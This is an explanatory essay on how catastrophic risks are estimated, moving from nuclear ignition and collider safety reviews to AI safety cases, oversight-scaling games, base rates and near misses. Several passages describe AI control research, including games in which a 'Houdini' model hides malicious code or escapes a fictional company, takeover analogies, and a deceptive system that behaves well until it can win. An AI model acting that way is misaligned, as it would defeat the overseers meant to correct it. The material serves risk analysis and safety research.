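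Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller explained the reasoning in a report dated 1946, a year after the first test. A fusion reaction spreads only if it heats the surrounding air faster than the air loses energy. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen nuclei would release with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. Where the physics was uncertain, they chose the assumption that made ignition more likely. For instance, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they came into contact. Even so, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, according to the summary reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

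These pessimistic assumptions protected the result against errors in the inputs, but not against a process missing from the model. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged a "distant probability" that the atmosphere could burn in some more complicated way, and called for further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, asked instead what it would take for a planet to ignite. They found that igniting the oceans would take about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as seawater contains and a bomb of 20 million megatonnes.

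None of this work produced a probability, but the physicist Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, is famous for giving one. In a 1959 interview with the writer Pearl Buck, he reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have given such a number. Kent asked Bethe, who suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

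### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999, some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine in New York State that smashes gold nuclei together, might destroy the Earth. One suggestion was that it could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that four unlikely things would all have to be true for this to happen: strange matter is stable, even very small lumps of it survive for a while, those lumps carry a negative charge, and the collider can make them.

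They also had evidence from the Moon. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking it for billions of years and have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei. The Moon is still made of ordinary matter. But a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so any strangelet it made would fly off at high speed and might break up before it did any harm. RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Another team, Dar and colleagues, therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up inside new stars and make them explode. The team used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to calculate that the risk over RHIC's ten-year run was below 2 in 100 million.

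That figure is an upper bound and, as Kent stresses, is consistent with a true risk of zero. But it depends on an argument with about 30 steps, by Ord and colleagues' count. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the bound itself. Jaffe and colleagues described one possible gap: a strangelet that decayed too soon to reach a star might still last long enough to do damage on Earth. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out another problem. People could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected bound was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, but RHIC had already been running for five years with a flawed argument for its safety.

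Interpreting the numbers also caused problems. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent objected. Kent then overstated one of the review's bounds by a factor of two, an error that stood until 2015.

The safety review of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva had a stronger argument. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy had struck the Earth, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. A separate calculation, *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008), gave 6 × 10²². Two results that close make a serious arithmetical error unlikely, but neither calculation addresses whether slow particles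 produced in the LHC would behave like the fast ones produced by cosmic rays.

For that, Ellis and colleagues relied on a series of arguments about microscopic black holes, each covering the case where the one before it failed. Theory predicts that these black holes would evaporate almost at once. If one didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, because the process that would neutralise it rests on much the same physics as evaporation. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun long ago, with no visible effect. Even neutral ones would have stopped inside very dense stars, and if they grew fast enough to threaten the Earth, those stars would not have lasted as long as they have.

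CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, reached this position by stages. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts that physicists first said no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but theorists undermined this assurance in 2001. CERN's next report relied on the theory that black holes evaporate, which one of the theory's pioneers questioned in 2004. Johnson thinks the pattern could mean that people were defending a conclusion they had already reached, and quotes Ellis calling the reviews a "foregone conclusion". Four of the five members of Ellis's group worked at CERN. This is a good reason to want outside reviewers, but it matters more that the replacement arguments were better than the ones they replaced.

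### Two objections

For most estimates, a flaw in the calculation could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. If Carlsmith's argument has a flaw, for example, the probability could be above or below 5%. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more. Doubt about the calculation should therefore raise very small estimates and, for the same reason, lower estimates close to 100%.

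How much doubt raises a tiny risk estimate depends on P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong. The collider case is less alarming than the formula might suggest. Jaffe and colleagues observed that the assumptions needed to defeat their evidence from cosmic rays would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. If that evidence failed, people would still have several other reasons to think the collider safe. Ord and colleagues thought nobody had a good basis for estimating P(X|not A), and wanted further analysis before the LHC started.

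Another objection is that the doubt never goes away, since any new argument might also be wrong. Ord and colleagues agree, but say that independent arguments reduce it. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, and their failures are unrelated, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that both rest on the same false assumption, the chance that both fail is at least 1 in 1,000. A common cause can defeat several arguments at once, as it can several safeguards. To reduce the doubt, Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculation, checking the theory's predictions about smaller and more frequent accidents, and appointing a "red team" to argue that the danger is real.

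They also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that readers should take published figures at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would rise to about one in 10 million.

### Applying the formula to AI

Developers may eventually support the release of a powerful AI model with a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety case puts the risk of catastrophe at one in 10 million, but there is a 1% chance that it has a serious flaw and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw adds 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005, to the risk, so the overall risk is about one in 2,000.

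The developer's own figure has practically no effect on this result. A claim of one in a billion would also leave a risk of about one in 2,000. Cutting the chance of a flaw to 0.1% would lower the risk to about one in 20,000, so checking the argument would achieve far more than refining the number. The result also depends on the 5%, because someone who stops trusting the safety case has to fall back on what they believed before reading it, and a person who already thought catastrophe very unlikely would use a much lower figure.

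The formula applies equally to confident pessimists. Suppose an argument puts the chance of doom at 95%, but there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 5%. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 68%, which is much lower but still frightening. If the other figures stayed the same, the chance of a flaw would have to exceed 50% before doom became less likely than not.

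A risk calculation for AI is probably much more likely to be flawed than the ones for the colliders were. Jaffe and colleagues could rule out extreme scenarios because physicists had tested the relevant laws across a wide range of conditions, and because cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions in nature. They warned that no bound is possible if "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions" are allowed. AI research has no settled theory that would show which assumptions are poor, and no equivalent of the evidence from cosmic rays.

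A risk model can be inadequate even if its mathematics is correct. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) derives exact results about how quickly AI capabilities and human oversight might grow when research labour is divided between them. In one of its examples, preventing runaway growth in capabilities isn't enough to keep oversight in step. But the paper acknowledges that treating the ratio of oversight to capability as a measure of safety is a modelling assumption. Safety cases are also at an early stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed a structure for one type, meant for AI models that might be working against their developers, but that nobody has yet demonstrated such a case.

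### The Compton constant

Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the risk anyway. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark wrote with three other researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that a superintelligent system escapes human control. The paper names the constant after Compton's estimate, which it gives as less than three in 100,000. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk it escaping human control* gives the estimate as one in three million, and Kent gives it as three in a million. The figure has therefore varied by a factor of about 90 in retelling.

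Engels and colleagues had AI models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. In one game, Houdini hides malicious behaviour in a computer program and the Guard looks for it. In another, Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company. They used the results to give each model Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A 400-point advantage means ten-to-one odds of winning. They then fitted lines showing how skill in each game rises with a model's general ability.

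Next, they considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so they multiplied the probabilities of success at each step and looked for the number of steps that gave the best overall chance. When the strongest system was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debating game, where a judge could be right half the time by guessing. The rate was 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in the hidden-code game and 9.4% in the escape game.

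Engels and colleagues do not present these results as estimates of the constant, which they would prefer to base on more realistic tests. Their calculation assumes that the links are independent and that the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested, and it uses a public popularity ranking of chatbots to measure general ability. The models were also playing roles set by a prompt, and pretending to escape is quite different from escaping. Even within this set-up, the chance of failure is 48% or 91% depending on the game. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark calculated the danger at 90%, a figure that could change a great deal with a different game.

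The constant describes a single attempt at oversight, so the total risk also depends on how often such attempts occur. Engels and colleagues propose a "control half-life", the time after which the chance of having kept control falls to 50%. If, for illustration, each attempt carried a 1% risk of permanent failure, the half-life would be 69 years with yearly attempts and less than six years with monthly ones. This assumes that the risk stays the same each time, but it could fall if people learn from attempts that nearly failed, or rise if the systems become harder to control.

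A company's published Compton constant would be P(X|A), so readers would still have to judge how likely the argument was to be flawed. According to PC Gamer, Tegmark hopes that several companies will calculate the constant using a standard method, so that agreement between them creates political pressure. A shared method would make the results comparable and help catch arithmetic errors. But every company's answer would then depend on the same model, so their agreement would be poor evidence that the model was right. Companies could test the model better by using different methods and explaining why their answers differed.

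## What the record of past disasters can show

The best evidence that colliders were safe was that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Few hazards have such a long record, and AI has hardly any. Where a record exists, the simplest way to estimate how often a hazard occurs is to divide the number of events by the length of the record. A volcano that has erupted five times in 1,000 years has erupted once every 200 years on average, which gives about a 0.5% chance of an eruption in any year. This method works well for common events whose causes stay the same. Global catastrophes are rare and their causes often change, so researchers have had to extend it.

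### From small impacts to large ones

Counts of craters and passing objects show that small asteroids far outnumber large ones, and that the numbers fall fairly regularly as size increases, so researchers can use the frequency of small impacts to help estimate the frequency of large ones.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists published estimates of about one impact per 500,000 years for asteroids at least 1 kilometre across, and one per 6 million years for those at least 5 kilometres across. Impacts therefore become twelve times as rare when the minimum width increases fivefold. If the same pattern holds between these sizes, an asteroid at least 3 kilometres across should hit about once in 2.7 million years. Willis and colleagues estimate once in 10 million years for that size, a roughly fourfold disagreement that is small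 for this field.

The frequency of small asteroid impacts can be used to estimate the frequency of large ones because the same process sends both kinds of asteroid towards the Earth. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, warn that this relationship is an average over long periods, and the number of dangerous objects may have varied. For AI, nobody knows whether small and large failures have the same causes. A chatbot's bad medical advice may have entirely different causes from a system's attempt to escape control. If so, counting failures of the first kind would not help estimate the risk of the second.

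### A limit on natural extinction

Human extinction has no past cases to count, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated an upper limit on the natural risk from how long humans have survived. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk from natural causes had been 1 in 14,000, their chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, which all but rules out a risk that high. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been 10%, so the true risk is probably lower. The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old, and applying the same 10% standard to that period gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 per year.

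This method covers every natural hazard at once, including undiscovered ones. The limits it gives are also consistent with other evidence. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species has at most about a 1 in 550,000 chance of dying out in any year, and the extinct human species *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years.

The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, which excludes nuclear weapons and AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. They take President Kennedy's estimate of at least a one in three chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and suppose that one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction. On these assumptions, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. Both inputs are guesses, but the natural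 limit is so low that even a small human-made risk would exceed it.

### When a few events do most of the harm

People can misjudge a hazard even when it has many past cases if its distribution is fat-tailed, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the total harm. Human height is not fat-tailed, so adding the tallest man on record, who measured 2.72 metres, to a crowd of 1,000 would barely change its average height. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines that Americans' heights were fat-tailed but had the same average as now, about 1.7 metres. One American would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. The average height of a few dozen Americans chosen at random would then probably be far from 1.7 metres.

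The standard mathematical form is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event exceeds size x is (m/x)^α. Here m is the smallest size counted, and a lower exponent α means a fatter tail. If disasters of some type kill at least 1,000 people and have an exponent of 1.1, the average death toll is m × α/(α − 1), or 11,000, although half of the disasters kill fewer than 1,900 people. The deadliest fraction p of events accounts for a share p^(1 − 1/α) of all deaths, so the deadliest 1% account for 0.01^0.091, or about two thirds.

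Suppose historians have records of 50 such disasters. There is a 60% chance that none of the 50 belongs to the largest 1%. If none does, the expected average in the records is about 3,800 deaths, roughly a third of the true average. Historians would therefore underestimate the danger more often than not, and checking their records more carefully would not reveal the mistake.

If the exponent of a Pareto distribution is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, and the average size of recorded events tends to keep rising as more occur. Wars appear to follow this pattern. Clauset tested a theory by the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson on 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. The smallest had 1,000 battle deaths and the largest, the Second World War, had 16.6 million. Among wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 0.53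 fitted the death tolls well. A new war began about every two years, with no clear change in that rate.

These results bear on whether a "long peace" began after 1945, as many scholars believe. Ten large wars, with at least 26,625 battle deaths each, began between 1914 and 1939, but only five began between 1940 and 2003. Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk of war never changed, and 62% of them contained a period at least as peaceful as the long peace. The pattern would have to continue for about another century before statisticians could confidently distinguish it from luck. In the same model, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century. The peace may still have real causes, such as trade and alliances, but there have been too few wars to show it.

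Wars probably have fat tails because they escalate. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examined yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and found that a tenfold or even hundredfold increase from one year to the next was about as likely as an equally large decrease, except in large civil wars, which tended to subside. A few increases in a row multiply into an enormous death toll, and models without escalation could not produce wars as large as the real ones. Epidemics also grow by multiplication. Whether AI disasters would have a fat tail therefore depends partly on whether one failure tends to cause more failures.

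In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected 72 disease outbreaks that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. In one test, they divided the deadliest outbreak's toll by the total for all outbreaks so far. If the underlying average is finite, this fraction should approach zero as the record grows, but it didn't. They estimated a tail equivalent to an exponent of about 0.6.

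The true average must be finite, since a disease cannot kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transformed the data to remove this ceiling, fitted the tail, and converted the result back with a maximum of 7.7 billion deaths. This raised the average from 4.9 million deaths to 7 million. Because ancient death tolls are unreliable, Cirillo and Taleb also made 10,000 versions of the data, changing each figure at random by up to 20%, and found that the tail stayed just as fat.

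Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a log-normal distribution, which is also very uneven but has a finite average, fits the same data equally well. Corral generated 72 artificial epidemics from this distribution, and they gave much the same results as the real ones in Cirillo and Taleb's tests. A Pareto tail was adequate only for the 21 epidemics that killed more than about 350,000 people. The historical average is still unsafe to use, because the log-normal distribution with Corral's fitted values has an average of about 25 million deaths, five times the average in the record, if deaths are not capped at the world population.

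### Weitzman's theorem

A tail can also become fatter because people don't know how variable something is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists expect 3 degrees of warming, on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The chance of more than 8 degrees is then about 1 in 3.5 million. If there is a 10% chance that the standard deviation is really 2 degrees, that chance rises to about 1 in 1,600. As in Ord and colleagues' formula, doubt about the model accounts for nearly all of the risk.

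The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008) that such doubt can leave a fat tail even after people have learned from the evidence. From this he derived the "Dismal Theorem", which holds that, under certain conditions, the expected loss from unlikely but extreme events has no upper limit. Cost-benefit analysis then fails, because a policy that slightly reduced the danger could seem to justify any cost.

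The economist William Nordhaus (2010) objected that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and society dislikes risk so strongly that the harm grows without limit as people approach losing everything. If the worst outcome counts as a very large but finite loss, the expected loss is finite too, just as a limited world population made the average size of an epidemic finite. The expected loss then depends heavily on the value someone assigns to the worst case, and no record can supply that value.

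### What a clean record proves

A record with no catastrophes can still be used to set an upper limit on the yearly risk. If that risk is p, the chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that would make such a record only 5% likely. For small risks, it is roughly 3 divided by n. The table gives this limit for natural extinction, for a nuclear exchange since 1945, and for an AI catastrophe since chatbots came into wide use in late 2022.

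| Catastrophe | Years without one | Highest yearly risk at 95% confidence | The same risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from natural causes | 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 0.15% |
| Nuclear exchange | 81 | 3.6% | 98% |
| AI catastrophe | 4 | 53% | Nearly 100% |

These limits are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it, and all three records are also compatible with a risk close to zero. People often cite the absence of nuclear war since 1945 as proof that deterrence works, but that record alone cannot rule out an annual risk high enough to make war almost certain within a century. Bringing the limit below 1% a year would take a record of about 300 years without nuclear war. The record also leaves out false alarms that might have led to war. The four-year record for AI rules out only an annual risk so high that hardly anyone has proposed it.

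A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the yearly chance of a disaster that has never happened by dividing 1 by two more than the number of years on record. It gives 1.2% for a nuclear exchange and 17% for an AI catastrophe. But it would give 17% for any danger from any four-year-old technology, however harmless, because with so few years of data the rule's starting assumption determines the answer. A better estimate for AI requires other evidence.

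Even the limits in the table assume that the risk was the same every year. If it varied, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note, a period without a disaster limits only the average risk over that period. The risk from older hazards does vary. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza has ranged from 0.27% to 1.75% since 1600. The rate at which wars begin seems to have been steadier, which Clauset calls a mystery, given how much else changed. Clauset could test this using 95 wars, but nobody can test whether a risk has been constant if the event has never happened.

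The risk from AI is unlikely to have stayed constant, because the systems of 2026 can do far more than those of 2022. If the yearly risk of catastrophe had been 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%, there would have been an 86% chance of four years without one, but if the doubling continued, the risk in the fifth year would be 16%. The risk might instead have fallen as developers improved their safeguards. In either case, people would most likely have seen no catastrophe.

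### The anthropic shadow

Even a long record cannot contain a catastrophe that left nobody to study it. Ćirković and colleagues argue that this observation selection effect leads people to underestimate some natural risks. In their example, a supervolcanic eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one.

Of 1,000 planets like the Earth under those conditions, about 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Only 50 of the 550 planets that still had inhabitants would therefore have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who took this frequency as the risk would put it at 9%, when the true figure is 50%. The error is larger for deadlier events. Ćirković and colleagues call the missing part of history the "anthropic shadow".

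Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked whether this effect undermined their limits on the risk of natural extinction. In their simplest model, it raised those limits by less than a factor of two. If extinction had been very likely, the few species that survived long enough to develop science would mostly have developed it quickly, so their histories would be shorter than our 200,000 years. The bias becomes severe only if developing science always takes about that long. The researchers find this implausible, partly because some human groups were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before others.

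*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) goes further and argues that no correction is necessary, because long survival is evidence that deadly events are rare, and this exactly offsets the bias that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Suppose that people find two eruptions in the past 22 periods, a frequency of one in 11. This history is more than 5,000 times as likely on a planet where the true rate is one in 11 as on a planet where it is 50%, the rate that the planets example might suggest. A planet with the higher rate would rarely get through 22 periods with only two eruptions. The chance of surviving two eruptions is the same on both planets, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

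Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth's eruptions from a safe distance. She would exist whatever happened here, so she has no reason to correct for survival. Jack lives on Earth but has the same geological evidence, and Thomas sees no reason for him to reach a different answer. The argument is convincing if Jack may treat humanity's survival as ordinary evidence. Philosophers disagree about how people should reason from the fact that they exist, and Thomas accepts that a full analysis depends on that question.

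The dispute matters most for natural hazards that could have killed our ancestors and that scientists know mainly from traces on the Earth, such as supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. It matters less for asteroids because telescopes can count them directly. The dispute also affects the collider debate, in which Tegmark and Bostrom had discounted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. If Thomas is right, that survival should count in full.

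The dispute hardly affects nuclear war or AI. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them. If the chance of a nuclear war since 1945 was 50%, and humanity had a 90% chance of surviving one, Ćirković and colleagues' formula implies that the true risk was about 6% higher than the record suggests. They add that deep history is generally a poor source of information about human-made dangers. The record for AI is weak because it is short and the technology keeps changing, and correcting for humanity's survival would not fix either problem.

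### Historical analogies for AI

Without frequencies, many writers on AI use analogies. A catalogue compiled in 2026 matches thirteen ways that superintelligent AI could go wrong with precedents from history, business and biology. In one, Hernán Cortés defeated the much larger Aztec Empire with a small force by allying with the empire's discontented subjects. In another, the Praetorian Guard, which protected the Roman emperors, murdered some of them and once auctioned the throne. In a third, Soviet planners set targets for nails by weight, and factories made a few huge, useless ones.

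Such cases can show that a mechanism is possible. Cortés's conquest of the Aztec Empire, for example, shows that a weaker party can overthrow a stronger one. Past cases also suggest what to investigate. The nail factories did what planners measured instead of what they wanted, and researchers can check whether AI systems do the same. Cortés depended on local allies, which supports Vermeer's view that an AI system would need to persuade people to help it.

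But the cases cannot show how likely any of this is, since the catalogue was compiled from cases that went badly. Other attempts at conquest failed, such as that of Pánfilo de Narváez, who landed in Florida with about 300 men in 1528, a few years after Cortés's victory. Only four of them survived. The catalogue also has ten examples of hired power turning against its employer, or at least escaping the employer's control. It leaves out the pope's Swiss Guard, most of whom died defending Clement VII when imperial troops sacked Rome in 1527. Hiring such power would be far more dangerous if the ten examples came from a total of 12 cases than if they came from 1,000.

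Critics also choose their precedents, as Narayanan and Kapoor did when they compared AI to electricity and the internet. The two sides disagree partly about which past cases AI resembles, and more examples from either side won't resolve that disagreement.

Researchers could estimate frequencies more reliably by defining the group of cases before looking at the outcomes. For instance, they could list every private army that European states hired between 1500 and 1800 and count how many turned on their employers. To apply the resulting frequency to AI, they would still need evidence from AI systems themselves that these systems behave like hired soldiers in the ways that matter.

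## Near misses and incidents as evidence

Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for an existential catastrophe, so people have to anticipate new dangers and accept in advance the sacrifices that prevention requires. But engineers in several fields have learned a great deal about disasters from events that stopped short of one. A near miss is an event that could have led to disaster but did not, because of safeguards or luck. If it completed some of the steps towards the disaster, it is also a precursor, and investigators can use it to learn about the remaining steps. In 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of such events.

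### The dispute over learning from failure

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people discover most dangers, and most remedies, through trial and error. A rule that forbids every trial not yet proven harmless would also forbid the trials that make people safer. In his view, the same act usually brings both safety and harm, as when a vaccine prevents many deaths and causes a few. Small trials keep the errors small, and a society that often corrects small errors gets better at coping with dangers nobody foresaw.

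Wildavsky was partly answering the philosopher Robert Goodin, who opposed nuclear power. Goodin accepted trial and error only where errors would be small and people could recognise and correct them immediately.

Many people in the AI industry expect AI to meet those conditions for some time. OpenAI has defended releasing its models in stages by arguing that society learns from each one, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case for AI as a normal technology also relies on organisations learning from minor failures. If they are right, many weaker systems will cause minor damage before any system is capable of enormous harm, which will give developers and legislators time to respond.

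Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, reject this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that small failures may come first, but argue that engineers can only practise on systems too weak to overpower people. The methods developed this way must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough, because nobody will be able to correct them if they fail. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the parts on the ground but cannot reach the probe after launch, and space agencies have lost probes to faults that ground tests missed.

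The two sides disagree about whether small failures resemble a catastrophic one, so they could agree on every past failure and still disagree about the future. If both kinds have the same causes, fixing the small failures makes a catastrophe less likely. But a system with long-term goals might behave well until it could win, as Carlsmith feared, and then there would be no small versions of the most important failure to learn from. That would require the system to be patient enough never to try too early. Less capable systems would probably make clumsy attempts first, which people could detect if they were looking. Other fields have decades of experience with whether people look for such warnings and what they conclude from them.

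### Scoring a reactor accident that did not happen

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a programme that assesses possible precursors to core damage, the overheating and breakdown of a reactor's fuel. Its analysts start with a model of the plant that lists the ways an initial fault could lead to core damage. They mark whatever failed in the real event as failed and leave everything else at its usual failure rate. The model then gives the probability that the remaining steps to core damage would have followed. An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

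Suppose, with invented numbers, that a storm cuts a plant off from the grid and one of its two emergency generators doesn't start. The other generator fails once in 50 attempts, and if it fails, the crew has a 1 in 20 chance of not restoring power in time. The score is 1/50 × 1/20, or one in 1,000. But if the first generator failed because of contaminated fuel that both generators use, the second might fail once in five attempts. The score would then be one in 100, even if the second generator worked during the storm.

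In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor. Only an inner lining about a centimetre thick still contained the pressure. It held and nobody was hurt, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put the probability of damage to the reactor core at about 6 in 1,000.

Analysts can also add up the scores and divide by the years of operation to estimate how often core damage should occur. Minarick and Kukielka did this in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982). They found 169 precursors in 432 reactor-years from 1969 to 1979, and estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. The best-known theoretical study, from 1975, had estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The industry disputed the higher estimate, and a few severe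 events accounted for most of it, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Still, the estimate drew on many more events than a simple count of meltdowns, which would have included only Three Mile Island.

The Three Mile Island accident had a precursor. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and misleading readings led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at only 9% power, so there was no serious damage. An engineer at the company that had built the reactor urged his colleagues to warn other plants. The warning had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island 18 months later, when a valve stuck open there and they made the same mistake.

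### False alarms of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command (NORAD) showed a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on alert, and fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. Within minutes, officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no sign of an attack. The screens had been showing a training scenario that had got into the live system. NORAD built a separate facility for such tests, but in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused further false alarms.

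On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

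In both cases, people had a second source of information that did not share the fault of the first. Both countries therefore learned something specific about how warning systems fail and which checks matter. The alarms are much less useful for estimating the chance of nuclear war. An NRC analyst can look up how often generators fail to start, but nobody has comparable figures for how often a leader would launch missiles after a false warning. The 1983 alarm was very dangerous if the Soviet leadership would have launched one time in ten, but there was a wide margin of safety if the figure was one in 10,000. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation. But Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and the alarm could have been more dangerous then than in a calmer year.

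### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of the booster rockets in cold weather. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities and managers the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

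The 24 successful flights before Challenger could not have settled the disagreement. The chance of 24 successes in a row was 79% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000. The damage to O-rings on some of those flights was much better evidence. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a seal a third of the way through, which NASA officials described as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

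The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned against flying in the cold. The discussion focused on flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The pattern became obvious when the commission later included the flights without damage. All four launches at about 17°C or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 launches at about 19°C or above. The air temperature at Challenger's launch was about 2°C.

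NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimate was much closer. To learn from near misses, investigators also need to know about the occasions when nothing went wrong.

### How near misses can lower caution

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University studied why people misread such warnings. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked participants to judge a manager who had made questionable decisions on an unmanned space mission. The decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either succeeded, succeeded only by luck, or failed. Participants rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one, and far more highly than the one whose mission failed.

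In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to keep driving a Mars rover when bad weather might damage it. Everyone received the same estimate of the danger, but those who knew the rover had come through similar conditions were more willing to drive on. They seem to have accepted the estimate but felt less at risk.

Dillon and Tinsley later found, with Matthew Cronin, that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. People who saw a past hurricane as a disaster that did not happen took fewer precautions against the next one, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more.

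The participants' choices were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with a real spacecraft. But NASA's managers reacted to the eroded seals in much the same way. A company whose AI system causes an incident without serious harm could likewise decide that its safeguards had worked.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

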